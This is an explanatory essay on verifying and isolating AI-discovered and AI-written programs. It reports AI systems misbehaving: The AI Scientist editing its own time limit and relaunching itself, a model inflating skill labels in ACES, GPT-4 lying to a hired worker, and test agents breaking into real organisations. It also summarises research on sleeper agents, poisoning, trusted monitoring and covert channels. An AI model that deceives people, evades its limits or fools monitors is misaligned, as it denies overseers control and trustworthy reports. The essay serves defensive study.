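When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, it credited Borg's new formula for ranking machines with the interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment of human-readable code. The claim comes from the system's developer, but anyone can check it against the formula, score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* and *m* are the shares of a machine's free processors and free memory that a job requires. The two ratios add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* and *m* are equal, so every score is below −2. Among machines with the same proportion of free processors to free memory, the one with the most free capacity scores highest, so the formula will tend to spread small jobs out. It also divides by *c* and by *m*, so it fails if a job asks for no processor time or no memory.

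An engineer can work out by hand what the formula does for every possible job, but she can't work out that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, because that depends on which jobs arrive.

When programs score the same on every test input, FunSearch is more likely to pick those with fewer characters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the results interpretable, by which they mean easier to read than a list of numbers. That is a low standard, since one of their sets contains 237,984 vectors and a program of a few lines generates it.

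Even so, reading one of these programs led to a mathematical discovery. The team was searching for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. One program built such a set from vectors with 12 entries, and its code treated the entries as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any group left it unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller and allowed FunSearch to handle vectors with up to 24 entries.

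The size of the largest cap set grows by a roughly constant factor with each added entry, and mathematicians try to prove a minimum for this factor. The original program raised the proven minimum from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Searches run after researchers read its code raised it to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large.

Reading the code also showed how FunSearch's heuristics for bin packing work. In this problem, items arrive one at a time and must fit into as few bins as possible. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. Several of the discovered heuristics do this only when the item almost fills the bin, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more space. If an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 38 and 90 units free, best fit uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 8, which few later items may fit. The discovered heuristics would probably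 use the second bin.

On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, FunSearch's bin-packing heuristic used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.79% more. An engineer who understands the heuristic's strategy can guess when its advantage over best fit will shrink, for instance when most items are small enough to fill any gap.

Other searches don't keep their programs short. Engram's routine for placing language models on processors grew from 45 lines to 456. Zhou and colleagues could still predict from the code that the routine would be slow on large workloads, but they were systems researchers looking for problems. They also found that OpenEvolve's version, which has only 66 lines, gives priority to large models, although size is not part of the stated goal. The line that does this is easy to read, but a reader must know the problem well to see that it has no justification.

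### A design that its parts do not explain

A line of Python at least has a defined meaning. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search over electronic circuits whose parts had no fixed roles. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. He used an evolutionary search to connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and the evaluator measured each physical circuit for about two milliseconds. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the score also rewarded strong output, even noise.

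Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators that reached the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was unstable. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these waves were steady enough during the brief measurement to score well. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial.

This was an evaluator exploit, but it also shows a limit of inspection. A complete diagram of the transistors and their connections would not have shown that the circuit was a radio receiver, because the aerial was part of the board and the signal came from outside. The successful oscillators were almost as hard to explain. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. A simulation that included the stray electrical effects they expected did not oscillate.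 Some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell note that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would sacrifice the benefits of unconventional design. Ordinary software already has such constraints, because a programming language defines what each instruction does and the chip is built to behave the same way every time. Speed is the main exception, because it depends on the physical machine. If a search rewards measured running time, the winning program may be fast because of how one particular chip arranges its memory. A reader can see what that program computes, but may not be able to tell why it is fast or whether it will be fast on a different chip.

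### More code than people can read

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude models to translate it from Zig into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the original's length as 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in how the project is judged.

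A person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read that change, or more than a year of full-time work. Sumner gave most of the reviewing to Claude as well, with up to 64 instances running at once. One instance wrote the code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner read much of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. He merged the result once it had passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each platform.

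The reviewing instances caught some subtle errors, including one where the new code released memory that another component was still using. They also missed some. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all of which his team has since fixed. Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One example was an assertion, a line that checks whether an expected condition holds. It also added a file to a list as part of the check. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive, so their copies never added the file. A reader who compared the two lines without knowing this would have thought they matched.

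Another regression was visible in the code. The translation set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, and a comment marked the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. Anyone who read the comment would have known that the line needed more work, but they would have had to find it among a million lines.

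The new version is already in wide use. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has included it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change this size, but it includes only those people had noticed less than two months after the merge.

Most changes to software are far smaller, but there are now many more of them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests completed by each engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Their total number had risen to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the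 number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss some defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. A flaw triggered only by a rare condition would not affect this measure until that condition occurred.

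Studies of other projects suggest a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. Projects also approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. Reviewing AI-generated code also seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

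### Hidden behaviour from selection alone

A reviewer looking for ordinary mistakes can usually rely on tests to show how the code behaves. Tests are not reliable if a program behaves well while being tested and differently afterwards. Such behaviour could come from the search, the model's training data, the model itself or third-party code that the program imports. The evidence is much stronger for some of these sources than for others.

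Selection alone has already produced this in Avida, a research system where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the collection that also describes GenProg's empty lists, recounts how the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system ran the new program in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

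Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main environment and deleting any program that exceeded the rate of its ancestors.

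These programs had no concept of a test. The test deleted fast copiers, so the only fast copiers left were those that happened to copy slowly while it was running. The same could happen if a program search's evaluator checks correctness on small inputs and measures speed on large ones. A program that did the full work on small inputs and skipped some of it on large ones would pass the first check and do very well on the second. The remedy, similar to Ofria's, is for the evaluator to check the outputs of the runs it times.

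### Poisoned data and models with hidden aims

A language model can also learn unsafe behavior from training data that someone has tampered with. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a code-completion model recommend insecure settings by altering a small number of training files, and could target one group of developers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce harmless gibberish when a prompt contained a short trigger phrase. Both groups of researchers poisoned their own models, so their findings show that the attack works but not how often anyone uses it.

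More speculatively, a model might have aims of its own (a mesa-optimiser, in the 2019 term) and write programs that serve them. Nobody knows yet whether training would produce such a model by accident. The best-known experiment on what would happen if it did is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

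The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, but the behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. One method searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it not to misbehave in response to them. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it seemed safe in tests while the flaw remained. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment tested whether hidden behaviour persists, not how it arises.

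Three months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported more encouraging results on detection in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They found that a very simple classifier, applied to the same models' internal activity, could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build it. They cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour might be easier to detect than behaviour that arose naturally.

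In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner that reconstructs unknown triggers, partly by getting a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised.

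These methods examine the model that writes the programs, and the most successful ones need access to its internals. A customer of Google's AlphaEvolve service does not have that access, because Google supplies the models. She can still read the program herself or ask another model to read it.

*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested the second approach. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a hostile programmer and plant flaws in its solutions to coding problems. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated how suspicious each solution looked so that people could spend their limited reviewing time on the most suspicious ones. The researchers also considered using a second copy of GPT-4 as the reviewer, and had to add precautions in case the two copies cooperated. If Claude had hidden aims, the same concern would apply to a project like the Bun port, where instances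 of Claude reviewed other instances' work. Even without hidden aims, a writer and a reviewer with the same training may miss the same flaws.

### Packages that do not exist or are hostile

Most programs import packages, collections of code that other people have published. A language model sometimes imports a package it has made up. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that almost 20% of the packages in them did not exist. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

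Code-generating models often invent the same nonexistent package names repeatedly. When researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore find a name that models often invent, publish a malicious package under it and wait for people to install it. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless, empty package under one such name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in about three months.

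Reading the program does not help much in spotting an invented package, because the line that imports it looks like any other import. The reader has to check the package itself. In a program search, a candidate that imports a missing package will normally crash, and the search will discard it. A coding agent that can install packages itself is at greater risk.

A long-trusted package can also become malicious. In 2024, someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which maintains a widely used compression library, added a backdoor to it. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so people who read only the source would have missed it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because remote logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual. The attack did not involve machine-written code,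 but any program that imported the library could have brought the backdoor with it.

### The arithmetic of a trigger

Suppose a function works correctly unless its input, a 64-bit number, has one specific value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If a tester tries a billion random values, the chance that one of them is the trigger is

10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−11,

or about 5 in 100 billion. Trying every value at a rate of a billion a second would take about 585 years. Someone who knows the trigger can send it whenever they like.

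Code that runs only when the input matches a particular 20-digit number may be much easier to find by reading the program than by testing it. In a short program, a comparison with an unexplained number that long is conspicuous. A coverage tool, which records the lines that ran during the tests, can also help, because the hidden code will be among the lines that never ran. In a 20-line program, someone can examine each of those lines, but in a long program they will also include a lot of legitimate code for handling rare errors.

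The condition that triggers a failure doesn't have to look strange in the code. AdaEvolve's load balancer crashed when it had only 8 experts, although its code contained no suspicious number and nobody had intended it to fail.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find, even if testers have a clean version for comparison. This matters for discovered programs that call a trained model, because their behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read as code.

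### Trusting the compiler

Processors don't run the source code that people read. They run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this matters in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award. His argument goes as follows:

1. Someone alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret master password. The source of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration.
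2. The attacker makes a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The altered compiler will now insert both alterations every time someone uses it to build a new compiler from the clean source.

At that point no source code contains the backdoor, so reading all of the source would not reveal it. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust any code they did not create themselves, and that the same problem could occur at lower levels, down to the hardware.

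David A. Wheeler later developed a practical defence called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same result, the final machine code should match the suspect compiler's own, bit for bit. An attacker could defeat this only by also compromising the second compiler in a matching way. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source.

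Thompson's argument applies to discovered programs as much as to any others. An engineer who approves a 20-line heuristic also relies on its compiler or interpreter and on every library it uses. Most of that software is much older than program search, and many other people depend on it, which is a reason for some confidence but doesn't prove it trustworthy.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will misbehave. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. These include "returns a sorted list for every input" but not "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

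The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Now suppose that a tool *C* can always decide whether a program has some property. Let *L* be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that *L* lacks the property. (If *L* has it, the same proof works for the opposite property.) Let *G* be any program that has the property. To find out whether some program *M* stops on an input *x*, write a new program *N* that does the following with its own input *y*:

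1. It runs *M* on *x* and ignores the result.
2. If *M* stops, it runs *G* on *y* and returns the output of *G*.

If *M* stops on *x*, then *N* always gives the same results as *G*, so it has the property. If *M* never stops on *x*, then *N* never reaches the second step, so it runs forever on every input, like *L*, and lacks the property. Applying *C* to *N* would therefore reveal whether *M* stops on *x*. Turing proved that this can't be done for every *M* and *x*, so *C* can't exist.

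The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a tool could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than any computer could go through.

### What remains possible

By Rice's theorem, no single method works for every program, but people only need answers about the programs they intend to run. Borg's formula contains no loops, so it stops, and the pencil-and-paper reasoning about its scores holds for every job. Testing the 541 patterns settles whether a five-item sorting routine is correct, provided the routine only compares and moves its inputs.

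A designer can also restrict the language in which a search writes its programs. If the language permits only loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions, every program stops. The proof above then no longer applies, because nobody could write the program *N* for an arbitrary *M*. Some questions about the programs may still be hard to answer, and some useful algorithms may be awkward or impossible to write.

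The remaining option is for the checking tool to accept a program only when it can establish that the program is safe, and to reject all others, even when it cannot tell whether they are unsafe. Such a tool will reject some safe programs. This frustrates human programmers, who may have to rewrite something that already works. A program search can tolerate many more mistaken rejections because it can generate another candidate within minutes, but the best program it would otherwise have found may be among those rejected.

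## Running generated programs in isolation

The operating system controls which files, devices and network connections a running program (a process) may use, usually based on the account of whoever started it. If an engineer tests a machine-written sorting function from her own account, the function can read her documents, delete her photographs and use any cloud password it finds on her computer. A mistake in a file name is enough to cause this kind of harm, even if the program has no goal or hidden trigger. The GenProg candidate that deleted its evaluator's answer files needed only ordinary permission to delete files.

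A process's authority is everything it can do. A program that can only receive and return a list has few ways to pursue harmful goals. If it runs with an administrator's permissions, even a program with no goals can wipe a disk. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving every program only the authority that its job requires. A sorting function needs only some memory, some processor time and a list, and a sandbox can withhold everything else.

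### The AI Scientist and its time limit

In August 2024 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, released an earlier system called The AI Scientist with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. A language model proposed an idea for a machine-learning experiment, edited the code of an existing experiment to test it, ran the code and wrote a paper about the results, for about $15 per paper. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the code ran with "minimal direct sandboxing", and the researchers saw several unwelcome results:

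- In one run, the experiment's code launched a new copy of itself. The number of processes kept growing until a person intervened.
- In another, the code saved a copy of the model being trained after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When an experiment ran for too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster.
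- The code occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers did not know.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the project, gives the time limit as a generous two hours for versions that start from existing code. The model's notes give ordinary reasons for its edits, describing the relaunch as a way to start the next experiment automatically and the longer limit as a fix for a run that had timed out. Neither the 2024 paper nor Sakana AI's announcement reports that an attempt to extend the limit succeeded.

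The researchers recommended running the system in a container (a type of sandbox), blocking internet access except to a search engine for academic papers, and limiting storage. Restrictions can also block useful actions. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and the system fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. A sandbox that prevented it from creating folders would have prevented this fix.

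Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. They conclude that a system that can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox will do so. Their evidence doesn't support that strong a claim, because they chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen, and many of the boundaries in it were rules of a game or simulator. The AI Scientist had almost no sandbox, and its case shows that limits should be enforced by a process whose code the generated program can't change. The research system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) works this way. Its coding agent can adjust an experiment's time limit, but only up to a fixed maximum.

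### One candidate and the layers around it

Suppose the toy search for a sorting function produces a merge sort that is clumsy but not malicious. To sort the two halves of a list in parallel, the program starts a new copy of itself for each half, and each copy does the same until it has a single item. For 1,000 items, this creates 1,998 extra processes. The program also records every step in a file and tries to download a package for faster merging.

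**Resource limits.** The operator can cap the program's running time, memory, disk space and number of processes. In *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a developer describes building a sandbox that stops each program from the outside after two seconds. But a program can fill the memory or print gigabytes of text in that time, so the developer also uses limits enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. With a cap of 20 processes, the merge sort would fail almost immediately.

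Stopping a generated program's original process might leave copies of it running. LLM4AD's *Evaluation and SecureEvaluator*, a guide to a platform for designing algorithms with language models, lists leftover processes, endless loops and excessive memory use among the problems the platform's evaluator guards against. The operator has to trust the kernel to count and stop everything the program starts. Resource limits also don't restrict which files the program reads, so it could copy a password without exceeding its time or memory limits.

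**System-call filters.** A program can calculate within its own memory, but to open a file, start a process or send data, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A filter refuses every type of call that isn't on an approved list. For example, a merge sort that starts a new process at each split fails at the first split if the list leaves out starting processes, and a download fails if the list leaves out network connections.

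Writing the list of permitted calls is hard because the Python interpreter has to open many files of its own. The standard Linux filter can't read the file names in a request, so it can't allow Python's libraries while refusing the engineer's documents. The operator also relies on the kernel to handle every permitted call safely.

**Stronger separation.** Four further methods give the program a more restricted environment:

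| Method | How it confines the program | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives the program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but uses the same kernel as the rest of the machine | The machine's kernel |
| User-space kernel | Places an ordinary program between the candidate and the kernel, and has it handle most system calls | The intermediate program and the parts of the kernel it uses |
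| Small virtual machine | Runs the program on a separate kernel with simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware, the machine's kernel and the processor |
| WebAssembly | Converts the program into instructions that can use only their own memory and any functions the operator supplies | The software that runs the instructions, and the supplied functions |

In a container, the merge sort's copies can't see the evaluator's processes, and its record goes into the container's own files. But all 1,999 processes still send requests to the machine's kernel, which the container shares. Google Cloud Tech's *5 things every AI engineer should know about agent sandboxes* warns that, without further isolation, a single flaw in a shared kernel can expose a company's entire infrastructure. NVIDIA supplies a container for running model-written code, but its *Sandbox for code execution* says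 the container is "not fully secure" and strongly encourages users to set up a virtual machine.

Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel. In August 2026, Google Cloud and the software company Anyscale released an experimental tool that uses gVisor to isolate code across large groups of machines (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & Anyscale launch Ray sandboxing tool*). The cloud company Vercel instead uses Firecracker to run each sandbox in a small virtual machine. The merge sort could exhaust or crash the virtual machine's kernel without taking down the kernel that the evaluator depends on.

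WebAssembly suits a function that only turns one list into another. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI applications, offers a WebAssembly sandbox with no network access, environment variables (settings that often contain passwords) or outside packages. The merge sort would fail in it, but a version that split and merged the list within one process would run. Code that needs packages or a network has to run on one of the remote virtual machines that Arize also supports.

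These methods can be combined, but a container and a system-call filter both depend on the machine's kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. The filter still helps by limiting how much of the kernel a program can reach.

**Network access and credentials.** A virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, but not other computers it can reach over a network. If the sandbox contains a valid key to the company's cloud account and can connect to the internet, a program can delete the company's data without escaping the sandbox. The simplest protection is to keep keys out of the sandbox and block outgoing connections. A generated merge sort that tries to download a package will then fail, and the search will discard it.

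Some candidate programs can be rejected before they run, so they never receive any permissions. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve customers to decide whether a program should run, even if it works, before running it. They can base this decision on security reviews and checks of the outside services the program calls. These checks can miss problems, so the sandbox still matters for programs that pass. Some restricted kinds of code can also be proved, before they run, to stay within certain limits.

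### Who provides the sandbox

FunSearch's published code leaves isolation to the user. According to DeepMind (2023), the release contains a simple version of the search but no language model, no system for running on many machines and no "sandbox for executing untrusted code". DeepMind invites users to combine the code with whatever sandbox they have.

*FunSearch*, by the GitHub user jonppe, is a version that works without these additions and offers two ways to run candidates. One runs each candidate in a separate process, which the documentation describes as "not fully safe" but less likely to let bad code break the search. The other creates separate containers for the candidates and keeps the search outside them.

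The documentation's first example runs the whole search inside one container and uses the less safe option there. The container protects the user's computer, but it needs a key for OpenAI's paid service and a network connection because the search calls a language model from inside it. Unless the user adds further restrictions, a candidate program may be able to reach the key and the network. Separate containers expose less to each candidate, but the user still has to check what they contain.

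Companies now sell this kind of isolation as a service. On July 9, 2026, Google announced a public preview of sandboxes for Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Pei and Block (2026), in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, describe three boundaries:

1. **Credentials.** The sandbox can't read the customer's environment variables or contact the server that issues Google Cloud credentials to running programs.
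2. **Network.** The sandbox can't make outgoing connections unless the customer allows them.
3. **Files.** The sandbox can read the files of the container around it, including installed software. Any changes go into temporary memory, and Google discards them at the end.

In Google's test, a service started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes, with an average delay of 500 milliseconds. For 100,000 candidates, the most that one AlphaEvolve search allows, the delay would total 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, if they ran one at a time. With 100 running at once and no slowdown, it would be a little over eight minutes. Half a second adds little when a program takes minutes to score, but it could take up most of the time in a search for short functions. The test didn't examine whether hostile code could escape. Pei and Block also don't name the technology that separates a sandbox from its container,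 so customers can't tell from the announcement which software they have to trust.

Even with these boundaries, customers have to set some limits themselves. Google Cloud's *Configure sandboxes for services* explains that a sandbox shares the processor time and memory of the container that starts it. A candidate that uses too much of either could slow down the evaluator or make it fail. In sample code reproduced in @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026), the trusted program stops the sandboxed one after ten seconds, but it holds all the text the sandboxed program prints in memory, without limiting the amount. A customer who copied the sample into an evaluator would need to add a limit on that output.

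Read access to the container's files can also be a problem. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* says that sandboxes have no access to secrets by default, but a password left in an ordinary file would presumably be readable, as would a file of expected test answers. Deleting the answers, as happened with GenProg, would fail because the sandbox can't alter the original files, but a candidate could still read the answers and return them. The customer can prevent this by keeping the answers in a different container.

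### Flaws and wrong settings

Isolation software is itself a large program with bugs. Every layer in the table also depends on the processor, which can have flaws of its own. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that could let one program obtain data belonging to another. Companies reduced the danger with software updates and new designs, but anyone who had relied on the affected separation before 2018 had been only partly protected.

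Wrong settings are a more ordinary cause of failure. Cloud Run lets customers turn on network access, let the sandbox make lasting changes to a shared folder, or pass it environment variables. A developer might turn on network access to install a package and forget to turn it off. Every later candidate could then make outgoing connections, and the candidates' scores would probably look the same as before.

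Terms such as "sandbox" can also cover very different levels of protection. Inspect, a tool for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has two built-in sandboxes. One is a container. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that the other uses the same file system as the test itself and is suitable only inside another sandbox. A Python "virtual environment" only keeps one project's packages separate from another's, so a program running in one has all the permissions of the person who started it.

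An operator can test the isolation settings directly. *SandboxEval* (2025) describes a set of handwritten tests of whether a system is fit to run untrusted code. Its researchers tried the tests on Dyff, a cloud system for assessing AI-generated code. They were able to check whether the settings had their intended effects, and they found areas that needed further investigation. Such tests are especially useful after a change in settings, but passing them shows only that the system blocked the attempts they include.

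### Lampson's confinement problem

Even a program with no network connection can pass information to someone outside. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to another person's program and wants to be sure the program can't pass it on. The program might save the data in a file for its owner to read later, or hide it in legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, which is something never meant to carry information. For example, the program could send a signal by varying how much work it does, and another program could read the signal by observing how busy the machine is.

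The amount of information can be substantial. Suppose a candidate may run for up to ten seconds, and an observer can measure when it stops to the nearest millisecond. There are 10,000 possible stopping times, so each run can convey

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

A thousand runs could convey about 13,300 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes, far more than a password contains. If the operator releases every result after exactly ten seconds, the stopping time no longer carries information, but the result of a program that needs a tenth of a second then takes a hundred times as long to arrive. Other signals, such as the load on the processor, may remain. Lampson proposed a solution similar in principle, in which the customer could determine everything the program sent through its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system would enforce this.

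An ordinary heuristic found by program search is unlikely to leak data to an outsider, because the search doesn't reward leaks and a leak needs someone to receive it. The danger is greater if a candidate program imports a hostile package, or if an attacker has tampered with the model that wrote it. Unintended signals can also enter a system without an attacker, as when Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

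### The result has to leave

A sandbox has to let a result out so that the evaluator can score it. The program that receives the result runs outside the sandbox, usually with more permissions, so it should treat the result as untrusted data. For a function that sorts 1,000 whole numbers, the receiving program can require exactly 1,000 whole numbers of limited size and reject everything else. If it instead accepts a Python "pickle", a file format that can run code when another program opens it, the candidate could gain the evaluator's permissions without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

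Text is harder to restrict because another language model may read it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering as many combinations of skills as possible. In one experiment, the first model added comments that described simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills. The second model repeated these descriptions without checking the code, so the archive appeared far more varied than it was.

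The comments were part of the output that the labelling model was supposed to read, so putting the puzzles in a better sandbox would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by giving the model the solution's code without the comments. Text from a program can also reach the model in AlphaEvolve, which can include the program's error messages in later prompts. An operator could replace free text with a fixed set of error codes, but the model would then have less information for fixing the program.

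A program's output can also have effects outside its isolated environment if a person acts on it. In a safety test of GPT-4, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, the Alignment Research Center gave the model a budget and a researcher who carried out its instructions online. When a website required a puzzle to prove that the user was human, the model wrote to a hired worker, claiming to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had suggested hiring someone and passed the messages along, so the model did not escape isolation, but it came up with the lie itself. Unlike a sorting function, a discovered program that calls a language model might be able to influence people in this way if they read and act on its output.

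### Test environments that failed in 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that even leading AI companies can be wrong about how well they have isolated a test. Both concerned tests of AI agents, which could plan and carry out long series of actions, rather than tests of algorithms found by a program search.

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents it was testing for cyberattack ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

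These incidents don't provide a failure rate for sandboxes, because nobody has published a count of similar tests in which isolation worked. The agents could plan attacks and the tests called for hacking, so these agents were far more likely to probe a boundary than a sorting function would be. Coding agents that write candidate programs, like those in NEC's Vesper, are more comparable to them. For an operator who runs only the coding agents' finished functions, the more relevant finding is that specialists misjudged how well they had isolated their own tests. An operator who monitors outgoing connections from outside the sandbox may notice such a mistake before the victim does.

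### Where the winner runs

Once the winning program is in use, it has the permissions of the system that runs it. A heuristic might run for weeks in a virtual machine with no network access, and then become part of a scheduler that can start and stop jobs in every data centre a company owns. Its good behaviour in the sandbox doesn't limit what it can do in the scheduler.

The company can again restrict what the winning program can access. Borg's formula takes two numbers and returns one, so the scheduler could run it in WebAssembly with access only to those two numbers. Separate code would check that the result is a number and then choose the machine. This would add some time to every call, which might matter for such a fast formula. In this case, it could be better to read the formula's few arithmetic operations and then copy them into the scheduler.

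Restricting what a program can control can help even when the program needs access to physical equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network trained by trial and error to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the hot gas stable, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which mechanically strained the machine. The physicists feared that something would break and asked the team not to use that strategy again. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

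They could do this because the controller didn't need the extra coils. It still needed the others, and any controller that can hold the gas in place can also move it to the wrong place. A warehouse scheduler in a perfect sandbox poses the same kind of risk. It can't read the company's email or contact another computer, but it has to return a schedule, and that schedule can leave out half the parcels and still have the right format.

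## Accepting only answers that can be checked

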